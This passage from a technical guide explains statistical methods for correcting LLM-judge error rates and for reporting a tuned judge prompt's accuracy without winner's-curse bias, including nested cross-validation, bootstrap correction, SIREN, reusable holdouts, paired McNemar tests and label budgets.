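A judge can agree with people most of the time and be nearly useless for this correction. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback that AI systems had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would agree with people 91% of the time. But its J would be 0.21, so a one-point error in its pass rate would shift the corrected estimate by almost five points.

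Jain and colleagues improved the estimates by combining all the judges. They wrote the pass-rate equation above for each of the 196 pairs of judge and feedback-writing model, then computed the 42 unknown rates that best fitted the observed pass rates. Human labels for some of the writing models kept the judges' shared leniency from biasing the solution. With labels for five writing models, the method estimated a sixth model's share of valid feedback to within 1.2 points on average. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points.

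The 1.2-point error is less impressive than it looks because the six labelled models performed so similarly. Five of them gave valid feedback 93% to 95% of the time. Predicting each model's rate from the average of the other five, without a judge, would have been wrong by only 2.3 points on average. Jain and colleagues also chose the method's weights by a search. If that search used the same six models, the 1.2-point error is itself a tuned score.

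### Correcting a comparison

Jain's regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades. Under that assumption, the difference between two models' judged pass rates is the true difference multiplied by J, so it shrinks but keeps its sign. If the error rates differ between models, applying the same correction to both can do more harm than good.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The last two methods used twice as many labels as shared Rogan–Gladen.

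| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The uncorrected gap between the models already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction more than doubled it. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the gap. It overstated the gap by nearly the same amount with a second judge, which suggests that the cause was an unlucky sample of labelled questions, not the judge.

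Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between them, before trusting a corrected comparison. This check would have caught the biology failure but not the mathematics one, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. With small samples, the interval will include zero for almost any difference in J. It is safer to label answers from both models and correct each model's results separately.

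*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested PPI-corrected significance tests on four real data sets and found that false alarms stayed near the intended rate. In simulations where the items to label were not chosen at random, however, some of the tests raised too many false alarms. A shop that labels mainly its most puzzling chats could have this problem.

### Labels already used for tuning

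All of these corrections assume that the team did not also use the calibration labels to choose the judge prompt. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that, for the basic method, the predictor must be "chosen without reference to either sample", labelled or unlabelled. In the paper's extreme example, a predictor reproduces every label it was fitted to, so all its errors on those labels are zero and the correction changes nothing.

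A tuned prompt can cause a milder version of this. With the inflated rates from the shop's example, Rogan–Gladen gives 81%, PPI gives 82% and PPI++ gives about 85%, all below the true 90%. The human labels on their own still give 90% on average, because tuning the prompt doesn't change them (unless the expert revises them to match the judge). A shop that has used all its labels for tuning should therefore estimate the pass rate from those labels alone and report it with its eight-point margin.

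*Cross-fitting* lets the shop use the same labels to tune the prompt and to correct the judge's errors. The shop could split its 60 labels into five groups of 12 and run an optimizer five times, leaving out a different group each time. Each of the five prompts then grades the unlabelled answers, and the shop corrects each result with the 12 labels left out of that run. The average of the five estimates is unbiased whatever the optimizer does. A person tuning by hand can't easily do this, because they would remember the labels from earlier rounds. The confidence intervals of Chernozhukov and colleagues also require the fitted predictors to settle towards a stable limit as the number of labels grows, which may not happen if each run produces a very different prompt.

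Fresh calibration labels don't help if a team chooses its prompt by the conclusion it produces. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 social science hypotheses using labels from 18 language models. By choosing among these models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could produce a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses that had no real effect, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real effects. Even without deliberate selection, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model kept false positives to around 10%.

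## How can the chosen prompt's accuracy be reported without bias?

The shop's chosen prompt agreed with 92% of its validation labels but would agree with only 86% of new ones. To report a figure close to 86%, the shop can score the prompt on labels it didn't use for tuning, or it can reuse the tuning labels and estimate how much of the 92% was luck. Reusing labels requires fewer of them, but most methods for doing so assume that nobody wrote a candidate prompt after reading errors on those labels.

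### One untouched held-out set

The simplest method is to freeze the chosen prompt and score it once on held-out answers. Only that prompt is scored on these labels, so the winner's curse can't arise, however many candidates the developers tried. The score is an unbiased estimate of the prompt's accuracy on answers of the same kind.

A single estimate can still be far from the true value. The table gives approximate 95% Wilson confidence intervals for the accuracy of a judge that matches 86% of the held-out labels, and for its sensitivity if about 15% of the answers are failures and the judge catches roughly 80% of them.

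| Held-out answers | Interval for accuracy | Failures among them | Interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74–93% | 8 | 41–93% |
| 100 | 78–91% | 15 | 55–93% |
| 400 | 82–89% | 60 | 68–88% |

With 50 answers, the interval for accuracy still includes the inflated 92%. Sensitivity is much harder to measure, and its interval spans 20 points even with 400 answers.

Adding failures to the held-out set narrows the interval for sensitivity. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to balance the categories in their labelled subset so that common ones don't dominate the evaluation. If the shop tests its judge on 50 failures and 50 acceptable answers, and the judge catches 40 of the failures, the interval narrows to 67–89%. However, raw accuracy on this balanced set no longer reflects accuracy on ordinary traffic. If the judge also passes 43 of the 50 acceptable answers, its raw accuracy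 is 83%, but weighting the two rates by the real mix of 85% acceptable answers and 15% failures gives 0.85 × 0.86 + 0.15 × 0.80, or 85%. The shop also has to find the extra failures without using the judge, because the failures a judge flags are the ones that are easy for it to detect.

The guarantee holds only if the held-out answers are used once. Suppose a team requires 85% agreement on 100 held-out answers before it will use a prompt. A prompt with a true accuracy of 80% passes this test 13% of the time. If the team tries up to five equally good prompts until one passes, the chance of a pass rises to 50% if their errors are independent, and to about 26% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Reading the held-out errors between attempts makes the bias worse, because the next prompt may then contain fixes for those particular answers. Fang and colleagues recommend setting the required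 level of agreement in advance, according to what the labels are for. This keeps the team from lowering the requirement later, but a second attempt on the same labels is still biased.

### Nested cross-validation

A team with 200 labels may not want to set half of them aside. Nested cross-validation uses every label for both tuning and testing, but never for both in the same run.

1. Divide the 200 labelled answers into five groups of 40, each with about the same share of failures. Keep answers from the same conversation together.
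2. Set one group aside and run the complete prompt search on the other 160 answers. This includes reading errors, writing candidates and choosing a winner.
3. Score the winner on the 40 answers set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other groups.
5. Average the five scores and report the result.
6. Run the search once more on all 200 answers and use the prompt it produces.

The standard evidence for nested cross-validation comes from classifiers of medical data, not prompts. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated random data sets with no difference between the two classes, so no classifier could beat chance on new cases. They then chose each classifier's settings by ordinary cross-validation. The estimated error of the best setting was too low because the same results had been used to choose it. They recommended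 nested cross-validation, which *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* describes as giving an "almost unbiased estimate of the true error".

The same would happen with prompts. If 200 labels were coin tosses and 20 arbitrary prompts had independent errors, the best prompt would match about 57% of the labels. Nested cross-validation would give an accuracy estimate of 50% on average.

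The whole search should be rerun for each group so that it has no access to the answers set aside. Running the search once, keeping its 20 candidates and redoing only the final choice for each group would save five searches, but it would remove only the luck in the final choice. In the earlier example, five narrow exceptions raised a score from 80% to 90% without improving true accuracy. Those exceptions would still fix the same five answers, whichever groups the answers fell into, so the average would stay at 90%.

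The result describes the search procedure, because the five scores belong to five different prompts and nobody has tested the sixth, which the shop ends up using. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about classifiers, and *Estimating misclassification error* warns against using cross-validation to estimate the error of one trained classifier. The difference can matter for prompts because repeated runs of the same search can produce prompts of different quality. The estimate may also be slightly low, because each of the five searches had 160 labels and the final one has 200.

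In return, the shop gets a more precise accuracy estimate. At 86% accuracy, the margin of error is about five points with 200 tested answers, compared with 11 for a held-out set of 40. The five-point margin is too narrow because the searches share most of their labels. Like cross-fitting, the method requires a search that a program can run from scratch.

### Rerunning only the choice

Some corrections need no new labels or model calls. They start from a table of which candidates judged which validation items correctly, with one row per item and one column per candidate. GEPA already records this.

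*Bootstrap bias correction* simulates the selection of the best-scoring prompt many times. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, 2017) introduced it as an alternative to nested cross-validation that needs less computation. For a shop with 50 validation answers, it works as follows.

1. Draw 50 rows at random from the table, with repeats allowed. On average, this leaves out about 18 of the answers.
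2. Find the candidate with the highest score on the drawn rows.
3. Score that candidate on the answers left out.
4. Repeat many times and average the scores from step 3.

This version of the bootstrap repeats the choice of prompt in every round and tests each winner on answers that weren't used to choose it, whereas the one in Chrome for Developers' guide resamples the results of a single prompt. With 20 prompts that are all 80% accurate, the estimate is 80% on average, while the winner's raw score is 85–91%, depending on how similar the prompts' errors are. If some prompts are truly better than others, the estimate tends to be slightly low, because each round uses only about 32 different answers to choose the winner.

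Tsamardinos reports that the method has less bias and variance than nested cross-validation and works with any performance measure. That should include kappa, but 18 answers contain only about three failures, so kappa would vary widely from round to round. An answer may also be drawn while a near-copy from the same conversation is left out. To prevent this, the shop could resample whole conversations, much as *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) resamples groups of rows, though it does so to save computation.

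The method has one serious limitation for prompt tuning. In the original setting, every entry in the table is a prediction for a case the model had not seen in training. A prompt doesn't meet that condition if someone wrote it after reading the errors on these 50 answers. The five narrow exceptions would also raise the score on the left-out answers, and the correction would not account for this increase.

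### Inference on winners

In *Inference on Winners* (2024), Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey assess the accuracy of the particular candidate that won by asking which true values would make its score plausible, *given that it won*.

Suppose two prompts have independent errors, each with a standard error of four points, and the winner scores 88%. If the other prompt scored 78%, the winner probably didn't need luck to win, and the corrected 95% interval is 79–96%, almost the same as the ordinary interval of 80–96%. If the other prompt scored 87%, the corrected estimate falls to about 78%, with an interval of 29–94%. A prompt that wins with a score well above its true accuracy typically wins narrowly, so a narrow win is weak evidence of how good the winner is.

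An interval that wide is useless, so the three economists also developed a hybrid method. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes it as first building intervals wide enough to cover all the candidates' true accuracies at once, then applying the correction assuming those intervals are right. In the example, if the first intervals have a 99.5% chance of covering both prompts' true accuracies, the winner's interval can't extend below about 76%.

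The hybrid method assumes normally distributed errors with a covariance that can be estimated from the data, which is a rough approximation for yes-or-no results on 50 items. According to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), its 95% coverage holds on average over the winners that new samples might produce, but isn't guaranteed for each winner. Berman and colleagues found the method stable in their simulations, but its intervals were wider than necessary.

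Even a good interval for the winner's accuracy doesn't show that the winner is the best candidate. *The Leaderboard Lottery* studied this for language models and found that, in data modelled on a public leaderboard, the top-ranked model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time. It recommends reporting a set of plausible winners, which would suit a shop whose top three prompts differ by one answer.

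### Subtracting the expected luck

A developer could also calculate how much luck should raise the score of the best of K prompts, and subtract that amount. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* compared two versions of this correction with four other ways to report a winner's score: the raw score, a simple split of the labels, a bootstrap, and cross-fitting. Cross-fitting here means choosing a winner on one part of the data, scoring it on another, then swapping the parts and averaging the scores.

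One version used the actual number of candidate prompts and corrected so much that it did worse than no correction. The other used the effective number, meaning how many independent prompts would behave like the real pool, and no other method had a lower mean squared error.

In the earlier example of 20 equally good prompts, with 50 items and a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score averages 84.7%, while its true accuracy is 80%. Subtracting the luck expected from 20 independent prompts removes 10.6 points and gives 74.1%. That is 5.9 points too low, a larger error than the 4.7 points by which the uncorrected score was too high. Treating the pool as three independent prompts removes 4.8 points and gives 79.9%.

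A team with 50 labels would find this harder to do well. The preprint estimated the effective number partly from the gap that number was meant to explain, using a larger set of stored results. A small team would have to rely on correlations between prompts, which are imprecise with 50 items. The correction in this example also assumes that all the prompts are equally good. If one is much better than the rest, luck contributed little to its top score, and the correction makes that score too low.

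Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulated A/B tests and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting estimated the chosen option's value with the least bias when the options were similar, while the uncorrected score did best when they were far apart. The smallest nonzero difference they simulated was 0.2 standard deviations, which equals eight percentage points for prompts about 80% accurate. Most rewrites differ by less than that, which favours cross-fitting. But the comparison is loose, because A/B tests show each option to different people, while all the prompts are scored on the same items. Berman and colleagues also point out that removing bias usually adds variance, so a corrected score can make it harder to tell whether a new prompt beats the current one.

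### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues propose SIREN, a method that uses a separate pool of labelled items to report accuracy after a search.

1. Run the optimizer on its own items and freeze a shortlist of the prompts it produced.
2. Score every prompt on the shortlist on every item in the separate pool.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. Use the scores on one half to give each prompt a weight, with higher weights for better scores.
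4. Use the other half to calculate the weighted average of the prompts' accuracies.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different splits and average the results.
6. To get a confidence interval, work out how much each item affects the final figure, both through the weights and through the accuracies. Then vary the importance of the items at random 2,000 times.

The last step doesn't rerun the optimizer, so SIREN needs much less computation than nested cross-validation.

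Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on task prompts for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Eleven open models answered questions in mathematics and law, with prompts from a random search or from DSPy at four budgets. The search used 100 questions, and the separate pool held 1,251 in mathematics or 1,101 in law. The table shows how many percentage points two reported figures were from SIREN's reference value. The uncorrected winner is the shortlisted prompt with the highest score on the pool.

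| Task and search | Uncorrected winner | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

These figures make the winner's curse look larger than it was, because the reference value is the accuracy of a "soft" rule that picks a prompt from the shortlist at random, according to the weights, and not the winner's true accuracy. In step 3, a prompt with accuracy s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), with τ set to 1 in these experiments. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the weights hardly differ. In a shortlist of ten, a prompt with 40% accuracy would get a weight of 10.9%, and nine prompts with 30% accuracy would get 9.9% each. SIREN therefore estimated something close to the shortlist's average accuracy, and most of the 3.06 points must be the best prompt's real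 advantage over that average.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing each method's estimate with its own target on fresh data. Across all 176 combinations of subject, search, model and budget, the winner's uncorrected score was only 0.22 points too high on average. SIREN's estimate was 0.05 points too low on average, but its typical error was similar, at 0.24 points compared with 0.22 for the uncorrected score. Each method correctly indicated in 165 of the 176 cases whether its tuned choice beat the default prompt. With more than 1,000 items and at most ten candidates, there was very little winner's curse to correct.

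The bias was much larger in a simulation with 500 items and 50 equally good candidates. The winner's score was 4.3 points too high, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's intervals. In another simulation, two systems were equally good, but one chose from 50 candidates and the other from three. The system with 50 candidates had the higher best score 94% of the time. A team should therefore not compare two judge models by their best validation scores if it tried more prompts on one of them.

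Lowering τ puts more weight on the top prompt and brings SIREN's target closer to the prompt a team would use. But Zhang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover always choosing the top scorer. When candidates were nearly tied, the 95% intervals for that rule covered the true value only 89.8% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also ran nested cross-validation with one model on the law questions, using 20 complete searches. The chosen prompts averaged 32.4% on the held-out questions, and SIREN gave 32.7%. The soft rule itself scored 32.0% on those questions, so the close match between SIREN and nested cross-validation is partly due to errors that cancelled out.

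A team with a separate pool of labeled examples can take the simpler option of testing its one chosen prompt on all of them. SIREN is more useful for comparing how well different optimizers do at a given budget.

### Can a held-out set survive repeated use?

Two methods from 2015 let a developer consult the same held-out set many times by limiting what each answer reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes one of them, Thresholdout, the algorithm behind Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout. A program keeps the held-out labels secret and compares each submitted prompt's score on the tuning labels with its score on the held-out ones. If the scores are close, the program returns the tuning score, so the developer learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts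 one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single label can affect the answers. With n held-out labels, a budget of B and noise of average size σ, the privacy loss is

ε = 2B / (σn)

If a developer chooses a prompt using only these answers, the prompt's held-out score will be, on average, at most e^ε times its true accuracy.

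Suppose the shop has 100 held-out labels and a budget of one disagreement. With noise of five percentage points, ε is 0.4, and the upper limit on the score of a prompt with 80% true accuracy is 119%, which rules out nothing. With noise of 20 points, ε falls to 0.1 and the limit is 88%, but the one held-out score the program reveals is then off by about 20 points. With 10,000 labels, noise of two points gives a limit of 81%. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows with the square of the size of the held-out set, but with 100 labels the constants in the guarantee cancel that benefit.

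The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions, is simpler. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again. This would mostly defeat the earlier developer's trick of combining 20 arbitrary rules, because few of those rules would beat the best score by enough to produce a new one.

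The union bound gives a rough estimate of the Ladder's guarantee. With a step of five points and 20 submissions, the organiser could publish at most about 130 billion sequences of scores. A bound covering every prompt that could follow from any of these sequences has a margin of 38 points with 100 labels and 12 points with 1,000. If the organiser published every exact score, the margin with 100 labels would be 68 points. The Ladder improves on this, but a 38-point margin is still too wide to support a report of 86% accuracy.

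Both methods may work better in practice than in these worst cases. A shop could ask a colleague to keep the labels and reveal only large improvements, which would probably reduce overfitting. It would still need fresh labels to report the final accuracy.

### A 64-item audit

Teams often want to report how much tuning improved a prompt, so they also need the starting prompt's accuracy. The audit that Hu and Tang tried on task prompts scores both prompts on items that the loop never used for selection. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the reported gain, in percentage points, by the number of validation items in the loop.

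| Source of the reported gain | 16 validation items | 64 validation items | 256 validation items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own validation scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Validation scores, shrunk | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit of 16 items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit of 32 items | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Audit of 64 items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit of 128 items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

A 64-item audit needs 128 extra model calls, a tenth of what a loop with 16 validation items uses to score candidates. The audit estimated the gain more accurately than the loop's own scores did when the loop used 16 or 64 validation items, but not when it used 256. With 256 items, the loop's own scores overstated the gain by 1.8 points on average, but their total error was smaller than that of the audit, which is unbiased but uses fewer items.

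The "shrunk" figures need no extra labels. Shrinking multiplies each accepted prompt's lead over the average candidate by the loop's estimate of the fraction of that lead that is real. With 16 items, this cut the average bias from 10.8 points to 0.7. But the correction was too strong for some tasks and too weak for others, with errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points for individual settings, because it can't detect luck that all the candidates share.

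The shop can estimate an audit's precision from q, the share of items that exactly one of the two prompts gets right. When the gain is small, the standard error of the measured gain is about √(q/n), where n is the number of items. With 64 items, the standard error is 4.0 points if q is 10% and 5.6 points if q is 20%. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

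### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on how the candidate prompts were written. If the shop wrote a fixed list of prompts without looking at its validation answers, it can use all of those answers' labels to choose a prompt and apply bootstrap bias correction. If anyone read the judge's errors on those answers, or a program used the scores to write new candidates, the shop needs to get labels on new answers or rerun the entire search.

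| Method | Labels needed | What it estimates | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched held-out set | 100–400 fresh labels for a margin of about 3–7 points | Accuracy of the chosen prompt | The team looks more than once and acts on the result |
| Nested cross-validation | No extra labels, but six complete searches | Average accuracy of the prompts the search produces | A person tunes by hand, or the reruns repeat only the final choice |
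| Bootstrap bias correction | No extra labels, but every candidate's result on every item | Average accuracy of prompts chosen this way from a fixed list | Validation answers influenced the wording of the candidates |
| Inference on winners | The same table of results | Accuracy of the chosen prompt, with an interval | Validation answers influenced the candidates, or items are few; near ties give very wide intervals |
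| Correction by effective number | The same table of results | Rough accuracy of the chosen prompt | Some prompts are much better than others, or the effective number is a poor estimate |
| SIREN | A separate pool, over 1,000 items in the main tests | Accuracy of a weighted random choice from a shortlist | The team reads the result as the accuracy of its single best prompt |
| Reusable holdout and Ladder | Thousands of labels for a useful guarantee | Scores that stay roughly valid over many looks | The team has only about 100 labels |
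| Audit of both prompts | 64 fresh labels for a typical error of about 6 points | Gain over the starting prompt | The real gain is only a few points |

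## Which selection rules and label budgets reduce overfitting?

If the shop chose the wrong prompt, an unbiased estimate of that prompt's accuracy doesn't improve the judge. The shop could choose better by requiring stronger evidence before it accepts a new prompt, or by getting more information from its labels.

### A paired test on 60 answers

The shop scores its current prompt and a rewrite on the same 60 labelled answers. The rewrite corrects nine of the current prompt's errors and makes four new ones, a net gain of five answers, or 8.3 percentage points.

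The exact McNemar test uses only the 13 answers on which the prompts differ. If the prompts were equally accurate, each would have an even chance of being right on any of these answers, and the rewrite would win at least nine of them about 13% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.13). This gain of more than eight points is therefore weak evidence. A split of ten to three would have given a p-value of 0.046.

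Testing the prompts on the same answers saves labels. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test, which scores both models on the same items, needed fewer items than a formula for independent samples would require, by a median factor of 2.15. The saving is larger when two systems make similar mistakes, as rewrites of one prompt usually do.

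The number of labels needed depends on the true gain d and on q, the share of items that exactly one of the prompts gets right:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d²

Here 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If the prompts differ on 15% of items, detecting a five-point gain takes about 460 labels.

| True gain | Prompts differ on 15% of items | 20% | 30% |
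|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,300 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 460 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 110 | 150 | 230 |

With 60 labels, even a one-sided test would detect the five-point gain only about 15% of the time. Larger studies also have limited power. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared prompting strategies for judges on 400 pairs of answers and estimated that two strategies would need to differ on 40 to 50 of them to produce a significant result. That is about right if the better strategy wins on 70% of those pairs, which is a true gain of four or five points across all 400. The study ran seven of these tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. If no strategy had an effect and the tests were independent, at least one would look significant 30% of the time.

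The shop can make the same comparison with far fewer labels if its judge only passes or fails answers. When two prompts give an answer the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so a human label on that answer can't change the difference in their accuracy. The shop could run both prompts on 460 unlabelled answers and have its expert label only the 70 or so on which they disagree, without showing which prompt gave which verdict. This measures the difference as precisely as labelling all 460, but it doesn't measure either prompt's own accuracy. Each new candidate also brings new disagreements to label. The reduction in labels follows from the arithmetic of the test, but none of the studies covered here tried this method on judge prompts.

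### When a stricter rule makes sense

A team that has to use one of two prompts can pick the higher scorer without a statistically significant result. In the example with a true gain of five points and 60 labels, the better prompt scores higher about 80% of the time, ties 8% and scores lower 12%. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 before switching from the worse prompt would keep it in use about 85% of the time.

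A stricter rule makes sense if switching has a drawback, for example that the new judge's pass rates wouldn't be comparable with last month's. It also makes sense if most rewrites are worse than the current prompt.

Under the *one-standard-error rule*, the developer ranks the prompts by complexity before scoring them, then keeps the simplest one whose score is within one standard error of the best. In the example with nine corrections and four new errors, the 8.3-point gain exceeds the difference's standard error of 5.9 points, so the shop would accept it. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, suggest the rule for choosing how to combine several judges when labels are scarce. The rule doesn't account for the number of candidates. Among 20 equally good prompts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best scorer beats the simplest by more than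 one standard error about 65% of the time. The support for using the rule on judge prompts is still only theoretical.

*Select-then-confirm* splits the labels in half. The developer picks the best rewrite on the first half and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the second. With 30 answers in each half, this check is fairly weak. A rewrite that is no better than the current prompt but differs from it on 15% of answers still passes about 40% of the time. Picking the best rewrite is also noisier because it uses only half the labels.

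*Shrinkage* combines the measured gain with a prior, meaning what rewrites usually achieve. If true gains have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of s, and the measured gain has a standard error of SE, then for a single rewrite

expected true gain = μ + s² / (s² + SE²) × (measured gain − μ)

Suppose rewrites make the prompt three points worse on average, with a standard deviation of four points. The shop's measured gain of 8.3 points then shrinks to an expected true gain of 0.6 points. The shop should still accept this rewrite, but it should reject any rewrite with a measured gain below about 6.5 points. If rewrites make no difference on average, the cutoff is zero, so the best rule is to pick the prompt that scores higher.

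The prior is hard to find. Hu and Tang estimated it for task prompts from pilot runs that scored every rewrite on a large held-out set. In one setting, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt gained 5.6 points on average, while later rewrites lost 9.4. A team without such a pilot would have to guess the prior.

### PACE: betting on each disagreement

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a paired test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on each item where the two prompts give different results. A win for the new prompt multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The test accepts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the items run out first.

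If the new prompt is no better, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks it. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, but a prompt with one loss needs ten wins, and one with four losses needs 15. The shop's rewrite, with nine wins and four losses, would finish with a stake of 2.4. It could pass only if its first eight differences were all wins, which has a less than 1% chance of happening if the items are in random order.

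ZayxShawn tested PACE on task prompts for small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 reused items to accept rewrites and 120 fresh items to check them. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it gave a very large gain. The simple rule of keeping every rewrite that scored higher accepted about three changes per run, 30–42% of which brought no improvement on the fresh items. PACE and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items both accepted only the useful change. Unlike the paired test, PACE could stop early, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

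In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. Most of the accepted changes failed to improve the prompt. The smallest model lost about five points of accuracy, but the largest lost none.

PACE is less suited to small gains. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE achieved 14 and the simple rule achieved all 18. Most improvements to a decent judge prompt are much smaller than 18 points. For a five-point gain with disagreement on 15% of items, the stake would take roughly 500 items to reach 20.

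The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tests 100 useless rewrites could accept five. It also holds only if the program tests one fixed candidate on fresh items. Choosing the best of several rewrites before the test violates that condition, and so does reusing the items in the next round.

### Why stricter rules did not improve whole searches

Hu and Tang's pre-registered study compared the basic rule, which keeps the best rewrite if it beats the current prompt, with three stricter rules: a McNemar test at the 5% level, select-then-confirm, and shrinkage with a prior from the pilot runs. The table shows the real gain, in percentage points, on held-out items after complete searches.

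| Rule | 7B model, TREC | 1.5B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K | Average, 64 items | Average, 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the higher scorer | 19.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | −1.1 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| McNemar test | 13.6 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.9 | 17.7 | −1.1 | 1.9 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Shrinkage | 15.8 | 20.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

The first four results columns are for searches with 64 validation items. None of the stricter rules beat the basic one on average. With 16 items, shrinkage finished 2.1 points behind (95% confidence interval −4.3 to 0.1) and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind, which could be due to chance. The McNemar test accepted three rewrites in 32 searches, compared with 69 for the basic rule.

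The same rules had looked better in Hu and Tang's tests of single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the basic rule lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, while shrinkage raised it by 0.28. Shrinkage did better mainly because it accepted rewrites only 8% of the time, compared with 44% for the basic rule. Nearly 60% of the rewrites accepted under either rule were harmful, so shrinkage was no better at telling good rewrites from bad ones.

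Lock-in may be one reason the advantage disappeared. It already makes it hard for a rewrite to replace a prompt that won partly by luck, and a stricter rule makes it harder. Hu and Tang ran a small test of this idea by drawing fresh items in every round. The basic rule then accepted twice as many rewrites as it did on reused items, but its final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This suggests that lock-in sometimes helps, though there were only three runs of each kind.

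Missing an improvement also does more harm in a search than in a single decision. If a strict test rejects a good first rewrite, later rewrites have to build on the poor starting prompt. This hurt the McNemar test's results on TREC, where early rewrites brought large gains. Rejecting nearly every rewrite did no harm on Banking77, where few of them helped.

These were task prompts, and most searches started from a single sentence. A team refining a judge prompt that is already good has fewer large gains to miss, so a strict rule might do relatively better there. But these results give no reason to expect a stricter rule to fix a search with too few labels. If switching prompts takes little work, a reasonable default is to keep the highest-scoring prompt, with the original included among the candidates.

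### More candidates or more items?

Optimizers often have a fixed budget of model calls, so scoring more candidates means scoring each on fewer items. The best split depends on how much the candidates' true accuracies differ. The next table applies Hu and Tang's selection model to different splits of 1,000 calls, assuming accuracies near 80% and errors correlated at 0.8. It shows how many percentage points higher the winner's true accuracy is than the average candidate's.

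| Candidates × items | True spread of 1 point | 2.5 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 250 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| 20 × 50 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 50 × 20 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 8.3 |

It is better to use the calls on more items when the candidates are nearly equal, and on more candidates when they differ a lot. *The Winner’s Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* found a similar pattern by resampling stored results for task prompts. On tasks near their accuracy ceiling, almost the whole budget should go to items, while trying more candidates helped on a task with room to improve.

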